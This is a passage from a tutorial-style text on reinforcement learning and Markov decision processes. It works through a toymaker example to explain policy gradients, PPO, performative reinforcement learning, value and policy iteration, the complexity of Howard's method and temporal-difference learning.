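| 0.025 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.47 | −0.26 |
| 0.35 | 2.00 | 0.88 | −2.67 |
| 0.75 | 4.29 | −0.11 | −7.19 |
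| 1 | 5.73 | −1.46 | −10.10 |

Steps up to about 0.72 improve the policy, but the bound guarantees an improvement only for steps up to about 0.05. According to Kakade and Langford, the bound is exact in a two-state example, so a better general formula would need more information about the problem.

Small steps aren't necessary when the action values are exact and the toymaker can choose freely in every state. The toymaker can then avoid actions with negative advantages, and the policy improvement theorem guarantees that a full switch won't lower the value of any state. A full switch can lower the value when the action values are estimates, or when a neural network can't improve its action in one state without making it worse in another. If each estimated value is off by at most 0.1, choosing the actions that look best can lower the true value by up to $2\gamma \times 0.1/(1-\gamma)$, which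 is 1.8 here.

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), introduced in 2015, turns the argument into a practical method. It maximises the change in total reward predicted from the old policy's occupancy, while keeping the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies' action probabilities small. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ. TRPO usually allows much larger policy changes than the theory covers, so its updates are not guaranteed to increase the total reward.

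Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from 2017, drops the explicit limit. For each recorded action it computes the ratio $\rho = \pi'(a|s)/\pi(a|s)$ and maximises the average of

$$\min\big\{\rho\,\mathrm{Adv}_\pi(s,a),\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,\mathrm{Adv}_\pi(s,a)\big\},$$

where clipping replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearer end of it, and $c$ is often 0.2. Suppose the toymaker advertises half the time and advertising has a positive advantage. Raising its probability to 0.6 increases the objective, but raising it further brings no extra credit. Clipping removes the incentive to go further without forbidding it, so updates aimed at other states can still push the ratio out of the range. Developers also use PPO to train language models.

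### The policy gradient theorem

Letting the step shrink to zero turns the lemma into a formula for the slope. Suppose the policy depends smoothly on parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network. The old policy's advantages average to zero under its own action probabilities, so a change from $\theta$ to $\theta+h$ gives

$$V_{\theta+h}(s) - V_\theta(s) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_x d_{\theta+h}(x)\sum_a \big[\pi_{\theta+h}(a|x)-\pi_\theta(a|x)\big]\,\mathrm{Adv}_\theta(x,a).$$

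The bracket is already of the same order as $h$. The change in occupancy therefore affects the result only at order $h^2$, and it disappears when we divide by $h$ and take the limit:

$$\nabla_\theta V_\theta(s) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_x d_\theta(x)\sum_a \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a|x)\,\mathrm{Adv}_\theta(x,a).$$

This is the policy gradient theorem, which Richard Sutton and colleagues published in 1999. It is useful because the right side does not require the slope of the occupancy, so a program can estimate the gradient from runs of the current policy. If the toymaker on Policy A starts advertising with probability $p$, the theorem gives a slope of 3.39. For $p = 0.1$ it predicts a gain of 0.339, and the true gain is 0.349. For $p = 1$ it gives the earlier prediction of 3.39, and the true gain is 4.82.

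One drawback of the occupancy weights is that states the current policy rarely visits barely affect the gradient. Kakade and Langford give a two-state example in which the policy at first spends 20% of its time in one state. Gradient ascent shifts the policy toward staying in the other state, the share of time spent in the first falls as low as one in ten million, and the average reward stays flat for a very long time.

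Policy mirror descent, the method Liu and colleagues study, instead penalises the policy's change in each state separately. With the KL divergence as the penalty, it multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\eta Q_\pi(s,a)}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A toymaker who decides every expense by tossing a fair coin would spend with probability 0.66 after one step with $\eta = 1$. The occupancy doesn't appear in this update, so the policy changes as fast in a rare state as in a common one, provided the state's action values are available. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) review the known convergence rates in *Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Learning*. With exact action values, the error after $K$ steps falls at least as fast as $1/K$, whatever the number of states, while ordinary gradient ascent can take exponentially long on some problems.

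### When deployment changes the environment

Everything so far assumes that the rewards and transitions stay the same when the policy changes, but rivals might respond to the new policy. Suppose that once the toymaker adopts Policy B, its rivals start spending too, so that each of the toymaker's expenses raises the chance of success by only 0.1 instead of 0.3, with the expected rewards unchanged. Policy B is then worth 4.40 starting from a success, which is 11.10 less than Policy A, rather than 6.70 more as the lemma predicted.

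Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a framework for such problems, building on *Performative Prediction* (2020), which dealt with predictions that change the data they are meant to predict. Deploying a policy $\pi$ produces its own transitions $P_\pi$ and rewards $r_\pi$. (These now stand for a whole environment with choices still open.) Write $V(\pi';\pi)$ for the value of following $\pi'$ in the environment that $\pi$ produces. Then

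- $\pi$ is performatively stable if no $\pi'$ has a higher $V(\pi';\pi)$, so there is no reason to change policy as long as the environment stays as it is;
- $\pi$ is performatively optimal if no $\pi'$ has a higher $V(\pi';\pi')$, so no policy does better once the environment has responded to it.

If the toymaker can choose only between A and B, Policy A is optimal but not stable. While the toymaker follows A, spending looks worthwhile. After the toymaker switches to B, the rivals respond, and saving looks better. A toymaker who keeps choosing the best policy for the latest environment will alternate between A and B forever.

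Even when a stable policy exists, it can be worse than the optimal one. Mandal and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions. If the policy picks the first action with probability $\theta$, the reward is $1/2 - \epsilon\theta$ for the first action and $1/2 + \epsilon\theta$ for the second. Always picking the second action is stable and gives a reward of 1/2 per period. Setting $\theta = 1/4$ raises the expected reward to $1/2 + \epsilon/8$, but that policy isn't stable, because the second action then has the higher reward.

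In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) extend the performance difference lemma to this setting by adding the change in rewards and the discounted effect of the change in transitions to each advantage. When the toymaker switches to B, the rewards don't change, but the new transitions lower the chance of success by 0.2, which subtracts 0.2 × 8.90 = 1.78 from the advantage per period. The total change is (0.67 − 1.78)/0.1 = −11.10, as expected.

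### Finding a stable policy

Repeated retraining finds the best policy for the current environment, deploys it, and starts again. Mandal and colleagues prove that this converges to a stable policy under two conditions. The rewards and transitions must respond gradually, changing by at most $\epsilon_r$ and $\epsilon_p$ times the change in the policy's occupancy measure. The objective must also include a penalty of $\lambda/2$ times the sum of squared occupancies, with

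$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}(2\epsilon_r + 5S\epsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

for $S$ states. Even with two states, $\gamma = 0.9$, fixed rewards and $\epsilon_p = 0.01$, $\lambda$ has to exceed about 34,000, which would swamp the toymaker's rewards. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so retraining may well converge with a much smaller penalty, but the theorem doesn't tell us when.

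Real responses can also be abrupt, in which case there may be no stable policy to converge to. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example with an optimal model but no stable one. One possible remedy is to draw a policy at random from a mixture at the start of each run, and to require only that no single alternative does better on average across the resulting environments.

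*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that whether stability can be achieved depends on which occupancy measure defines it. Local stability weights an alternative policy's advantages by the deployed policy's occupancy, the same substitution as before. A simple learning rule achieves local stability with an error that falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, however abruptly the environment responds. Global stability uses the alternative's own occupancy, and sometimes no mixture of policies achieves it.

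A two-stage case of Mandal's counterexample shows why. Each stage has one safe action and one that always fails, and the process earns a reward only if it survives both stages. The safe action is the same at both stages, and it is whichever action the deployed policy chooses less often. If the deployed policy is equally likely to favour either action slightly, each environment occurs half the time and the survival probability is about 1/4. Changing the action at only one stage doesn't raise this probability on average. Always choosing the same action at both stages raises it to 1/2, because the process survives in one environment and fails in the other. The deployed policy's occupancy doesn't reflect this gain because it doesn't count how much more often the alternative would reach the second stage.

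Mandal recovers approximate global stability by assuming that the transition probabilities out of each state and action never differ from some fixed reference by more than $\epsilon_P$ in total. The remaining gap is at most $\gamma\epsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^3$. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon_P = 0.01$, this bound is 9. No value can exceed 10, so the bound barely restricts the gap. Mandal also proves that a learner with a limited number of runs can't always get the gap below $\gamma\epsilon_P/(8(1-\gamma))$, which is about 0.011 here. The best achievable guarantee could lie anywhere between these two bounds.

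### Finding an optimal policy

Two recent methods aim directly for the performatively optimal policy instead of settling for a stable one. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the slope of $V(\pi;\pi)$ by deploying slightly altered policies and comparing the results, so they don't need a formula for the environment's response. They prove that their method converges in polynomial time if the response is smooth, every policy visits every state often enough, and a bonus for randomised actions is large enough to outweigh the response. The resulting policy is optimal for the reward plus that bonus.

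Basu and colleagues add terms to the policy gradient for how the rewards and transitions change with the policy, which requires a model of those changes. In a grid-world test, their method reached a value of about 18, while two methods that look for stable policies made little progress. Their theoretical guarantee is less reassuring. When rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, it allows a shortfall of $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, half the range of possible values, even for the special family of environments where the bound is tightest.

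## How hard is it to find the best policy by evaluating and improving?

The toymaker has only four stationary deterministic policies, so finding the best by evaluating them all takes four small calculations. With two actions in each of 100 states, there are about 10³⁰ policies, too many to evaluate individually. The standard methods instead use the values computed so far to decide which actions to change.

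### Value iteration

Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest value any policy achieves from state $s$. These values satisfy the optimal Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big\}.$$

For a fixed policy the equation was linear, and inverting a matrix solved it. The maximum makes this one nonlinear, but sweeps still work. Value iteration starts from any guess $V_0$ and keeps applying the right-hand side:

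$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V_k(s') \Big\}.$$

If no entry of $V_k$ is off by more than $\delta$, the total for each action is off by at most $\gamma\delta$, and so is the largest of those totals. Each sweep therefore multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, as it did for a fixed policy, and the equation has exactly one solution. A policy that chooses a maximising action in every state under that solution is optimal, because no action has a positive advantage over it.

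For the toymaker at $\gamma = 0.9$, starting from zero, the first sweep of value iteration gives 6 for a success and −3 for a failure, with no spending in either state. The second gives 7.78 and −2.03, with spending in both states, which remains the best choice in every later sweep. Value iteration therefore finds Policy B on the second sweep, although it takes 72 sweeps to bring the values within 0.01 of the exact 22.20 and 12.31. Not spending is best on the first sweep because $k$ sweeps from zero cover only $k$ periods, so the first sweep covers only one.

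Value iteration takes longer to find the best action when another is almost as good. Suppose a toymaker with $\gamma = 1/2$ can either sell a design for 0.999 now or license it for 1 per period, starting next period. The licence is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, slightly more than the sale. But $k$ sweeps count only the first $k-1$ licence payments, so value iteration selects the sale until the eleventh sweep. If the sale price is 0.999999, it selects the sale until the twenty-first. The two problems have the same states and actions and differ only in the number of digits in the sale price.

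### Howard's policy iteration

Howard's method avoids this problem by working out the whole future of a policy before changing it. Each round has two steps:

1. Evaluate the current policy exactly, by solving its Bellman equation.
2. In every state, switch to the action with the highest action value, keeping the current action if it ties for the highest.

The method stops when no action changes. The policy's values then satisfy the optimal Bellman equation, so the policy is optimal. Every round that changes an action raises the value of at least one state and lowers none, so no policy can repeat and the method must eventually stop.

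With average reward, the method instead compares the test quantity $r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,h(s')$, where $h(s')$ is the relative value of state $s'$ under the current policy. Suppose the toymaker starts with Policy A, which has a gain of 1 and relative values of 10 for a success and 0 for a failure.

| State | Action | Test quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (success) | no advertising | 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 11 |
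| 1 (success) | advertise | 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 12 |
| 2 (failure) | no research | −3 + 0.4 × 10 = 1 |
| 2 (failure) | research | −5 + 0.7 × 10 = 2 |

Spending has the higher test quantity in both states, so the method selects Policy B after one round. Evaluating B gives a gain of 2 and the same relative values as before. The test quantities are therefore unchanged, so the method selects B again and stops.

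If the gain depends on the starting state, the method compares gains first and test quantities second, in the same order as the two nested equations for multichain problems.

A round of policy iteration takes more computation than a sweep of value iteration, because it includes a full evaluation, but it gets at least as close to the optimal values. Applying one sweep to the current policy's values gives what the toymaker would get by using the improved actions once and then going back to the old policy. Using the improved actions forever is at least as good. So each round of policy iteration also reduces the largest loss relative to the optimal values to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size.

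Many programs use modified policy iteration, which replaces the exact evaluation of the current policy with a few sweeps. With one sweep per round, it is value iteration, and with more sweeps it approaches Howard's method.

### The linear program

We can also find the optimal values by linear programming, which means minimising or maximising a linear function subject to linear constraints. Give every state a positive weight $\mu(s)$ and

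$$\text{minimise } \sum_s \mu(s)\,V(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V(s') \;\text{ for all } s, a.$$

If some $V$ meets every constraint, a sweep of value iteration can't raise any of its entries, and neither can further sweeps. The sweeps converge to $V^*$, so $V$ is at least $V^*$ in every state. Since $V^*$ also meets the constraints, it is the minimum. The toymaker's program has two unknowns and four constraints, and at the solution (22.20, 12.31) the two constraints for spending hold with equality.

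Every linear program has a partner, its dual, with the same optimal result. Here the unknowns of the dual are the expected discounted numbers of times $x(s,a)$ that the process is in state $s$ and the decision maker takes action $a$:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s'|s,a)\,x(s,a), \quad x \ge 0.$$

If the weights $\mu$ add up to 1, they can serve as the distribution of the starting state, and $x$ is then the occupancy measure divided by $1-\gamma$. Solving the dual therefore means finding the best occupancy measure the process allows. Limits such as a cap on research spending can be added as constraints, though the best policy may then have to be randomised.

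The feasible solutions of the dual form a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat sides, and its corners are the deterministic policies. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in the 1940s, moves from one corner to a neighbouring one. In an MDP, each step changes the action in one state. Under Dantzig's rule, the method makes the change with the largest advantage, then evaluates the new policy. At $\gamma = 0.9$, starting from Policy A, advertising and research both have an advantage of 0.67. If the toymaker adds advertising first, the advantage of research rises to 0.95, and a second step reaches Policy B, which Howard's method reached in one round.

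### What counts as fast

An algorithm for MDPs is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic operations is at most a polynomial in the number of states and actions, however many digits the rewards, probabilities and discount factor have. Graur, Sidford and Tu (2026) explain in *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that a stricter definition also limits the memory the algorithm uses. Without this limit, an algorithm could square a number $n$ times, which takes only $n$ multiplications but produces a number with about $2^n$ digits.

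A weakly polynomial algorithm may need more operations when the numbers in its input have more digits. Value iteration at $\gamma = 1/2$ is weakly polynomial, as the offers of 0.999 and 0.999999 illustrate.

Howard's method is strongly polynomial if the discount factor is fixed. Yinyu Ye proved this in 2011, for Howard's method and for the simplex method with Dantzig's rule. For $S$ states and $m$ actions in total, Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, state Ye's limit on the number of rounds as being of order

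$$\frac{mS}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{S}{1-\gamma}.$$

They improved on it, and Bruno Scherrer later simplified the argument and brought the bound for Howard's method down to order $\frac{m}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$.

The proof shows that bad actions disappear permanently. Let $\ell$ be the current policy's largest loss in any state, relative to the optimal value. By the performance difference lemma, this loss is a weighted average of how far the policy's actions fall short of the best ones, divided by $1-\gamma$. So at least one action falls short by at least $(1-\gamma)\ell$. Any policy that uses this action in the same state loses at least $(1-\gamma)\ell$ there. After $k$ rounds, the largest loss is at most $\gamma^k\ell$, so once $\gamma^k$ is below $1-\gamma$, no later policy can use that action in that state.

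At $\gamma = 0.9$ this takes 22 rounds. With 100 states and two actions in each, Howard's method must eliminate 100 actions to leave a single policy, so it needs at most 2,200 rounds to find the best of about 10³⁰ policies. The 22 rounds become 459 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 6,905 at $\gamma = 0.999$. The bound grows a little faster than $1/(1-\gamma)$, which can reach 10²⁰ when the discount factor is written with twenty digits. So the theorem does not show that Howard's method is strongly polynomial when the discount factor is one of the inputs.

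That is not a weakness of the proof, because John Fearnley constructed average-reward MDPs in 2010 on which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of states. Romain Hollanders and colleagues did the same for discounted MDPs in 2012. Those examples rely on random transitions. There was more reason for hope with deterministic MDPs, where each action leads to one certain next state. Ian Post and Ye proved that Dantzig's rule is strongly polynomial on these problems whatever the discount factor, and the worst known examples for Howard's method needed only a quadratic number of rounds.

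### A policy that counts in binary

Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, settled the question in September 2026. Howard's method can need exponentially many rounds on deterministic MDPs, even with at most two actions per state. Together with the earlier results, this gives the following worst cases:

| Problem | Howard's method | Dantzig's rule |
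|---|---|---|
| Any MDP, fixed discount factor | strongly polynomial | strongly polynomial |
| Deterministic, discount factor as an input | exponential | strongly polynomial |
| Deterministic, average reward | exponential | strongly polynomial |

In this construction, the policy encodes a binary number, and the method repeatedly adds 1 to it. Each digit corresponds to a state with two actions, one for 0 and one for 1. Choosing 1 leads to a path that gives a reward and then an equal loss two steps later. Discounting makes the later loss count for slightly less, so the path yields a tiny net gain. This gain roughly doubles from each digit to the next, so the value of a policy is nearly proportional to the number it encodes.

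Setting every digit to 1 at once would therefore be best among these policies, and Howard's method does try it, but auxiliary states spoil the attempt. The construction keeps two copies of the number, each as a loop through all its digits. Going from 011 to 100, for example, takes five rounds:

1. Every digit of the first copy switches to 1, because each switch is profitable by itself. In the same round, auxiliary states switch to side branches at the positions where the next number should have a 0. These branches lead into the second copy's loop, which still holds 011.
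2. The digits at the marked positions switch to 0, and the first copy now holds 100. But it isn't yet a loop, and its path ends up in the second copy.
3. The first copy closes into a loop of its own. The profit from 100 now recurs forever, and it exceeds the profit from 011.
4. States in the second copy switch to paths that lead into the better loop.
5. The second copy takes on the digits 100 and becomes a separate loop again.

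The next round starts the same process from 100. Each of these steps is an improvement given the values at the time, but together they raise the stored number by only 1. A counter with $d$ digits has $118d+9$ states and takes at least $5(2^d-2)$ rounds. With 20 digits, it has 2,369 states and takes more than 5.2 million rounds. Each extra digit adds 118 states and roughly doubles the minimum number of rounds.

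Dantzig's rule evaluates the policy again after every change, so it never makes a change based on values that an earlier change has made outdated. Zhong and Ye report that on the four-digit version, it can go from 0000 to 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111, apart from changes at auxiliary states. Each digit changes once, the most profitable one first. Howard's method needs at least 70 rounds on the same problem. Zhong and Ye attribute the difference to "algorithmic anarchy", since in Howard's method each state picks its own best action without regard to the others.

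Stopping early doesn't help either, because the 20-digit counter needs more than 1.3 million rounds just to halve the initial gap between the policy's value and the best value. The slowness also doesn't depend on enormous rewards. In another version, all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 88, and the number of rounds still grows faster than any polynomial, though more slowly than in the first.

The discounted examples need a discount factor extremely close to 1. For the 20-digit counter, it differs from 1 by less than $10^{-1426}$. This is why the result does not contradict Ye's theorem, which assumes a fixed discount factor.

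The average-reward version has no discount factor to tune. It has up to four actions per state, and the number moves back and forth between two groups of states, taking three rounds per move. It also refutes a conjecture from Thomas Dueholm Hansen's 2012 thesis that, on deterministic average-reward problems, Howard's method never needs more rounds than there are state-action pairs. Zhong and Ye's formulas give a counterexample with 352 states and 1,144 such pairs. After 1,529 rounds, the policy's gain is still below 0.021 from every state, while the best policy has a gain of at least 0.88.

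Howard's method is polynomial for average-reward problems whose rewards are small whole numbers. Zhong and Ye prove that with $S$ states and rewards below some limit $R$, it takes at most on the order of $S^3R$ rounds. At least once every $S$ rounds, the method creates a new loop, and each new loop raises the sum of the gains over all states by at least $1/S$. With discounting there is no minimum increase, because two loops with the same average reward can differ in value only through the timing of their rewards, and that difference can be arbitrarily small.

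### Worst cases and ordinary ones

Dantzig's rule solves the counter problems in polynomial time, and the best policy is never more than one switch per state away. But Howard's method takes exponentially many steps to reach it from one particular starting policy.

In practice, Howard's method usually stops after a handful of rounds, even when there are many thousands of states. This is known from long experience rather than from a theorem. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto also note in their textbook on reinforcement learning how few rounds it often takes. One explanation is that Howard's method resembles Newton's method for solving equations, which replaces a curve with its tangent and solves the tangent's equation exactly. Howard's method replaces the maximum in the optimal Bellman equation with the actions that currently attain it, then solves the resulting linear equation exactly. Such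 methods tend to converge very fast near the solution.

The counters, by contrast, need carefully matched path lengths and rewards, and the discounted version also relies on exact ties between actions. It seems unlikely that a stock-control or maintenance problem would have this structure by accident, though no one has proved that it can't. In practice, the computation needed for each evaluation of a large model is usually the obstacle, rather than the number of rounds.

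Dantzig's rule has the better guarantee on deterministic problems but isn't always the better choice. It changes one action per evaluation, so if 10,000 states need a different action, it needs at least 10,000 evaluations, while Howard's method may well need only ten.

### Exact answers from approximate ones

Graur and colleagues use the elimination of bad actions as an algorithm in its own right. Approximate values take much less computation than exact ones, and fast methods for finding them exist, but nobody knows in advance how accurate they must be to identify the best actions. Graur and colleagues therefore use approximate values only to rule actions out.

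If the approximate values are within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal ones, every advantage calculated from them is within $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$ of its true value. The algorithm can therefore discard any action whose calculated advantage is below $-(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$, because that action must be worse than the best one. Suppose the toymaker knows the optimal values to within 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.9$, which makes the threshold −0.19. Saving has a true advantage of −0.67 in both states, so its calculated advantage is at most −0.48. The toymaker can discard saving in both states, so only Policy B remains.

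The full algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Pick any policy and evaluate it exactly.
2. Replace each reward by the action's advantage over this policy, so that the policy itself now has a value of zero everywhere.
3. Solve the new problem approximately.
4. Discard every action that fails the test. If none does, the chosen policy is optimal.

The second step replaces the rewards so that the ones that matter are about as small as the policy's remaining loss. Without this step, a solver whose accuracy is relative to the rewards would have to be extremely precise when a policy is within a millionth of optimal but the rewards run into the thousands. After the replacement, a moderate accuracy, which depends only on $\gamma$, is enough to discard at least one action of any policy that isn't optimal.

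This takes at most about $m$ repetitions. If the algorithm picks the policy at random each time, it discards more actions on average, and the expected number of repetitions falls to about $S$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is because a random policy is likely to include some of the worst remaining actions, and the test uses the policy's worst action as the standard for discarding others.

For 1,000 states with ten actions each and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound on the number of operations is about $10^{16}$ for Ye's 2005 interior-point method, $2 \times 10^{13}$ for Howard's method, and $4 \times 10^{10}$ for the randomised algorithm with a fast approximate solver. (These figures omit constants and logarithms, and use 9/4 as the exponent of matrix multiplication.) The last bound depends on the discount factor only through the logarithm of $1/(1-\gamma)$. But this logarithm grows with the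 number of digits in $\gamma$, so the algorithm isn't strongly polynomial when the discount factor is an input.

### Linear programming and any discount factor

Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that linear programming is weakly polynomial. Whether it is strongly polynomial was one of the main open problems in optimisation, and Graur and colleagues still listed it as open in summer 2026. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm. Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026) describes the algorithm as one of several advances in the area, and Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* lists the problem as one of two big open problems in optimisation that OpenAI resolved that week.

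A strongly polynomial algorithm for all linear programs also solves every discounted MDP in strongly polynomial time, however close the discount factor is to 1. This is a short inference from the linear program for a discounted MDP, which has one unknown per state and one constraint per action, with the discount factor appearing only in the coefficients. The same reasoning applies to average-reward MDPs, including multichain ones, because they also have a linear program. The exponential examples for Howard's method still hold, because they apply only to that method. We can't conclude from this that the new algorithm is fast enough to be useful.

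The other big problem was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which OpenAI disproved in the same release. According to the conjecture, one can get from any corner of a polytope to any other in a number of steps polynomial in its dimension and number of sides. Because the conjecture is false, a simplex method that walks only from corner to corner can't be polynomial for all linear programs. Huiberts points out that practical simplex programs don't walk strictly from corner to corner, and that the smallest polytope OpenAI constructs has a dimension of about $10^{10^{19}}$.

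In an MDP, any two corners are at most $S$ steps apart, because changing the action in one state at a time turns any deterministic policy into any other. The difficulty is choosing which action to change at each step.

### When an opponent makes some of the decisions

In a stochastic game with perfect information, two players with opposite interests take turns, and only one of them chooses the action in each state. Suppose a rival decides whether the toymaker can do research after a failure. The equation for state 2 then has a minimum in place of the maximum. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the toymaker still advertises, the rival always blocks research, and a successful toy is worth 20.31 instead of 22.20.

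The linear program above no longer works, because minimising the values can set each one to the maximum of several options but not to the minimum. Policy iteration does extend to two players, and Hansen and colleagues proved that this version, called strategy iteration, is also strongly polynomial for a fixed discount factor.

It was long an open question whether these games have a polynomial algorithm when the discount factor is not fixed. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists results that OpenAI had released by 7 October, includes a quasipolynomial algorithm, whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. By late November there was a polynomial algorithm, which Kalai lists next to the linear programming result. Kalai calls it polynomial rather than strongly polynomial, so the number of operations may still depend on how many digits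 the rewards and probabilities have.

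## How can a policy be evaluated from its own experience?

The methods so far require known transition probabilities and rewards. Suppose the toymaker follows Policy A without knowing the transition probabilities, and has only a record of whether each toy succeeded and what it earned. The toymaker wants to use this record to estimate the true values of the two states, which at a discount factor of 0.9 are still 15.49 for a success and 5.60 for a failure.

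One option is to estimate the transition probabilities first and then solve the Bellman equation. With $S$ states, that can mean storing $S^2$ probabilities, while Monte Carlo and temporal-difference methods need only one value estimate per state.

### Monte Carlo estimation

Monte Carlo estimation averages the returns that actually followed a state. To value a successful toy, the toymaker starts from a success, adds up the discounted rewards, repeats this many times and takes the average. With a step size $\alpha$, the same idea becomes a running update after each return $G$:

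$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[G - V(s)].$$

Setting $\alpha$ to one over the number of returns so far gives their plain average. A run that never ends has to be cut off, but after 70 periods the omitted rewards would add less than 0.01 to the return.

Apart from the effect of that cut-off, every return has the right expected value, so the average is unbiased even if the states leave out something that matters. But the returns are noisy. The return from a success has a standard deviation of 19.0, so getting the standard error down to 0.5 takes about 1,450 independent runs, or 100,000 periods. The toymaker also learns nothing from a run until it is over.

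### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning doesn't wait for the return. Its simplest version, TD(0), uses the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of the next state. The update is

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t), \qquad V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the TD error, now calculated from estimates instead of exact values. With both estimates starting at 0 and a step size of 0.1, three periods of Policy A might go like this:

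| Transition | Reward | TD error | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| success → success | 9 | 9 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 9 | success: 0 + 0.1 × 9 = 0.90 |
| success → failure | 3 | 3 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = 2.1 | success: 0.9 + 0.1 × 2.1 = 1.11 |
| failure → failure | −7 | −7 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −7 | failure: 0 + 0.1 × (−7) = −0.70 |

The loss in the third period at first lowers only the estimate for a failure. It doesn't affect the estimate for a success until the next time a success turns into a failure.

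Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, put temporal-difference learning in its general form and gave the first proof that it converges. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had already used the idea in 1959, adjusting its evaluation of one position towards its evaluation of the next.

TD(0) uses a target that is less noisy than the full return but biased while the value estimates are wrong. If the estimates were exact, the one-step target $R_t + \gamma V(S_{t+1})$ would have a standard deviation of 7.5 from a success, compared with 19.0 for the full return. But while both estimates are still 0, the target averages only 6, far below the true value of 15.49. This bias shrinks as the estimates improve.

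### Between one step and the whole run

An $n$-step return counts $n$ actual rewards before it falls back on an estimate:

$$G^{(n)}_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1}R_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(S_{t+n}).$$

Its bias is at most $\gamma^n$ times the largest error in the estimates. Using more steps reduces the bias but adds noise, as the table shows for a toymaker who starts from a success under Policy A.

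| Steps $n$ | Largest share of the estimates' error that carries over | Average target if the estimates are 0 | Standard deviation if the estimates are exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 6.00 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 81% | 7.35 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 59% | 9.59 | 15.2 |
| 10 | 35% | 12.01 | 17.8 |
| all (Monte Carlo) | 0% | 15.49 | 19.0 |

The averages in the third column are the same numbers that 1, 2, 5 and 10 sweeps gave when the model was known.

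TD($\lambda$) mixes all these returns, giving the $n$-step return a weight of $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1}$ for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0$ only the one-step return counts, and as $\lambda$ approaches 1 the mixture approaches the full return. If the estimates stay fixed during the run, the difference between the mixture and the present estimate is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}.$$

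This holds because the $n$-step return differs from $V(S_t)$ by the discounted sum of the first $n$ TD errors. The error $\delta_{t+k}$ appears in every return with more than $k$ steps, and those returns have a total weight of $\lambda^k$.

A program can therefore correct its estimates for earlier states as soon as each TD error occurs. It keeps an eligibility trace for each state, a number that it multiplies by $\gamma\lambda$ every period and raises by 1 when the process visits the state. Each TD error then changes every state's estimate in proportion to that state's trace. For the three transitions above with $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimates end at 0.75 for a success and −0.70 for a failure. The success estimate is lower than before because it now includes part of the third period's loss.

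Sutton shows that with $\lambda = 1$ and changes applied only at the end of a run, the total change is the same as under Monte Carlo estimation. But the program spreads the calculation over the run and doesn't have to store every state it passed through.

### What the methods do with a fixed batch of data

Monte Carlo and TD(0) can give different answers from the same fixed set of data, even when a program goes through the data repeatedly until its estimates settle.

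In an example adapted from Sutton's paper, a player has recorded ten games that passed through a certain bad position and lost nine of them. The one game the player won reached the bad position from a novel position, which appeared in no other game. Monte Carlo estimates a 100% chance of winning from the novel position, because the only game that visited it was a win. TD(0) estimates 10%, because the novel position led to the bad one, from which the player won only one game in ten.

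Monte Carlo finds the values that fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. Sutton proved that TD(0) converges to the exact values of the model that makes the recorded transitions most likely. In that model, each transition probability equals the transition's frequency in the record. TD(0) therefore reaches the same answer as estimating the model and solving the Bellman equation, without storing the model.

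The 10% estimate is better if positions have the Markov property. But if the bad position always leads to a win when it follows the novel one, the Monte Carlo estimate is right. Sutton mentions this as a case where TD can do worse. The states are then poorly chosen, because the position leaves out something that affects the result.

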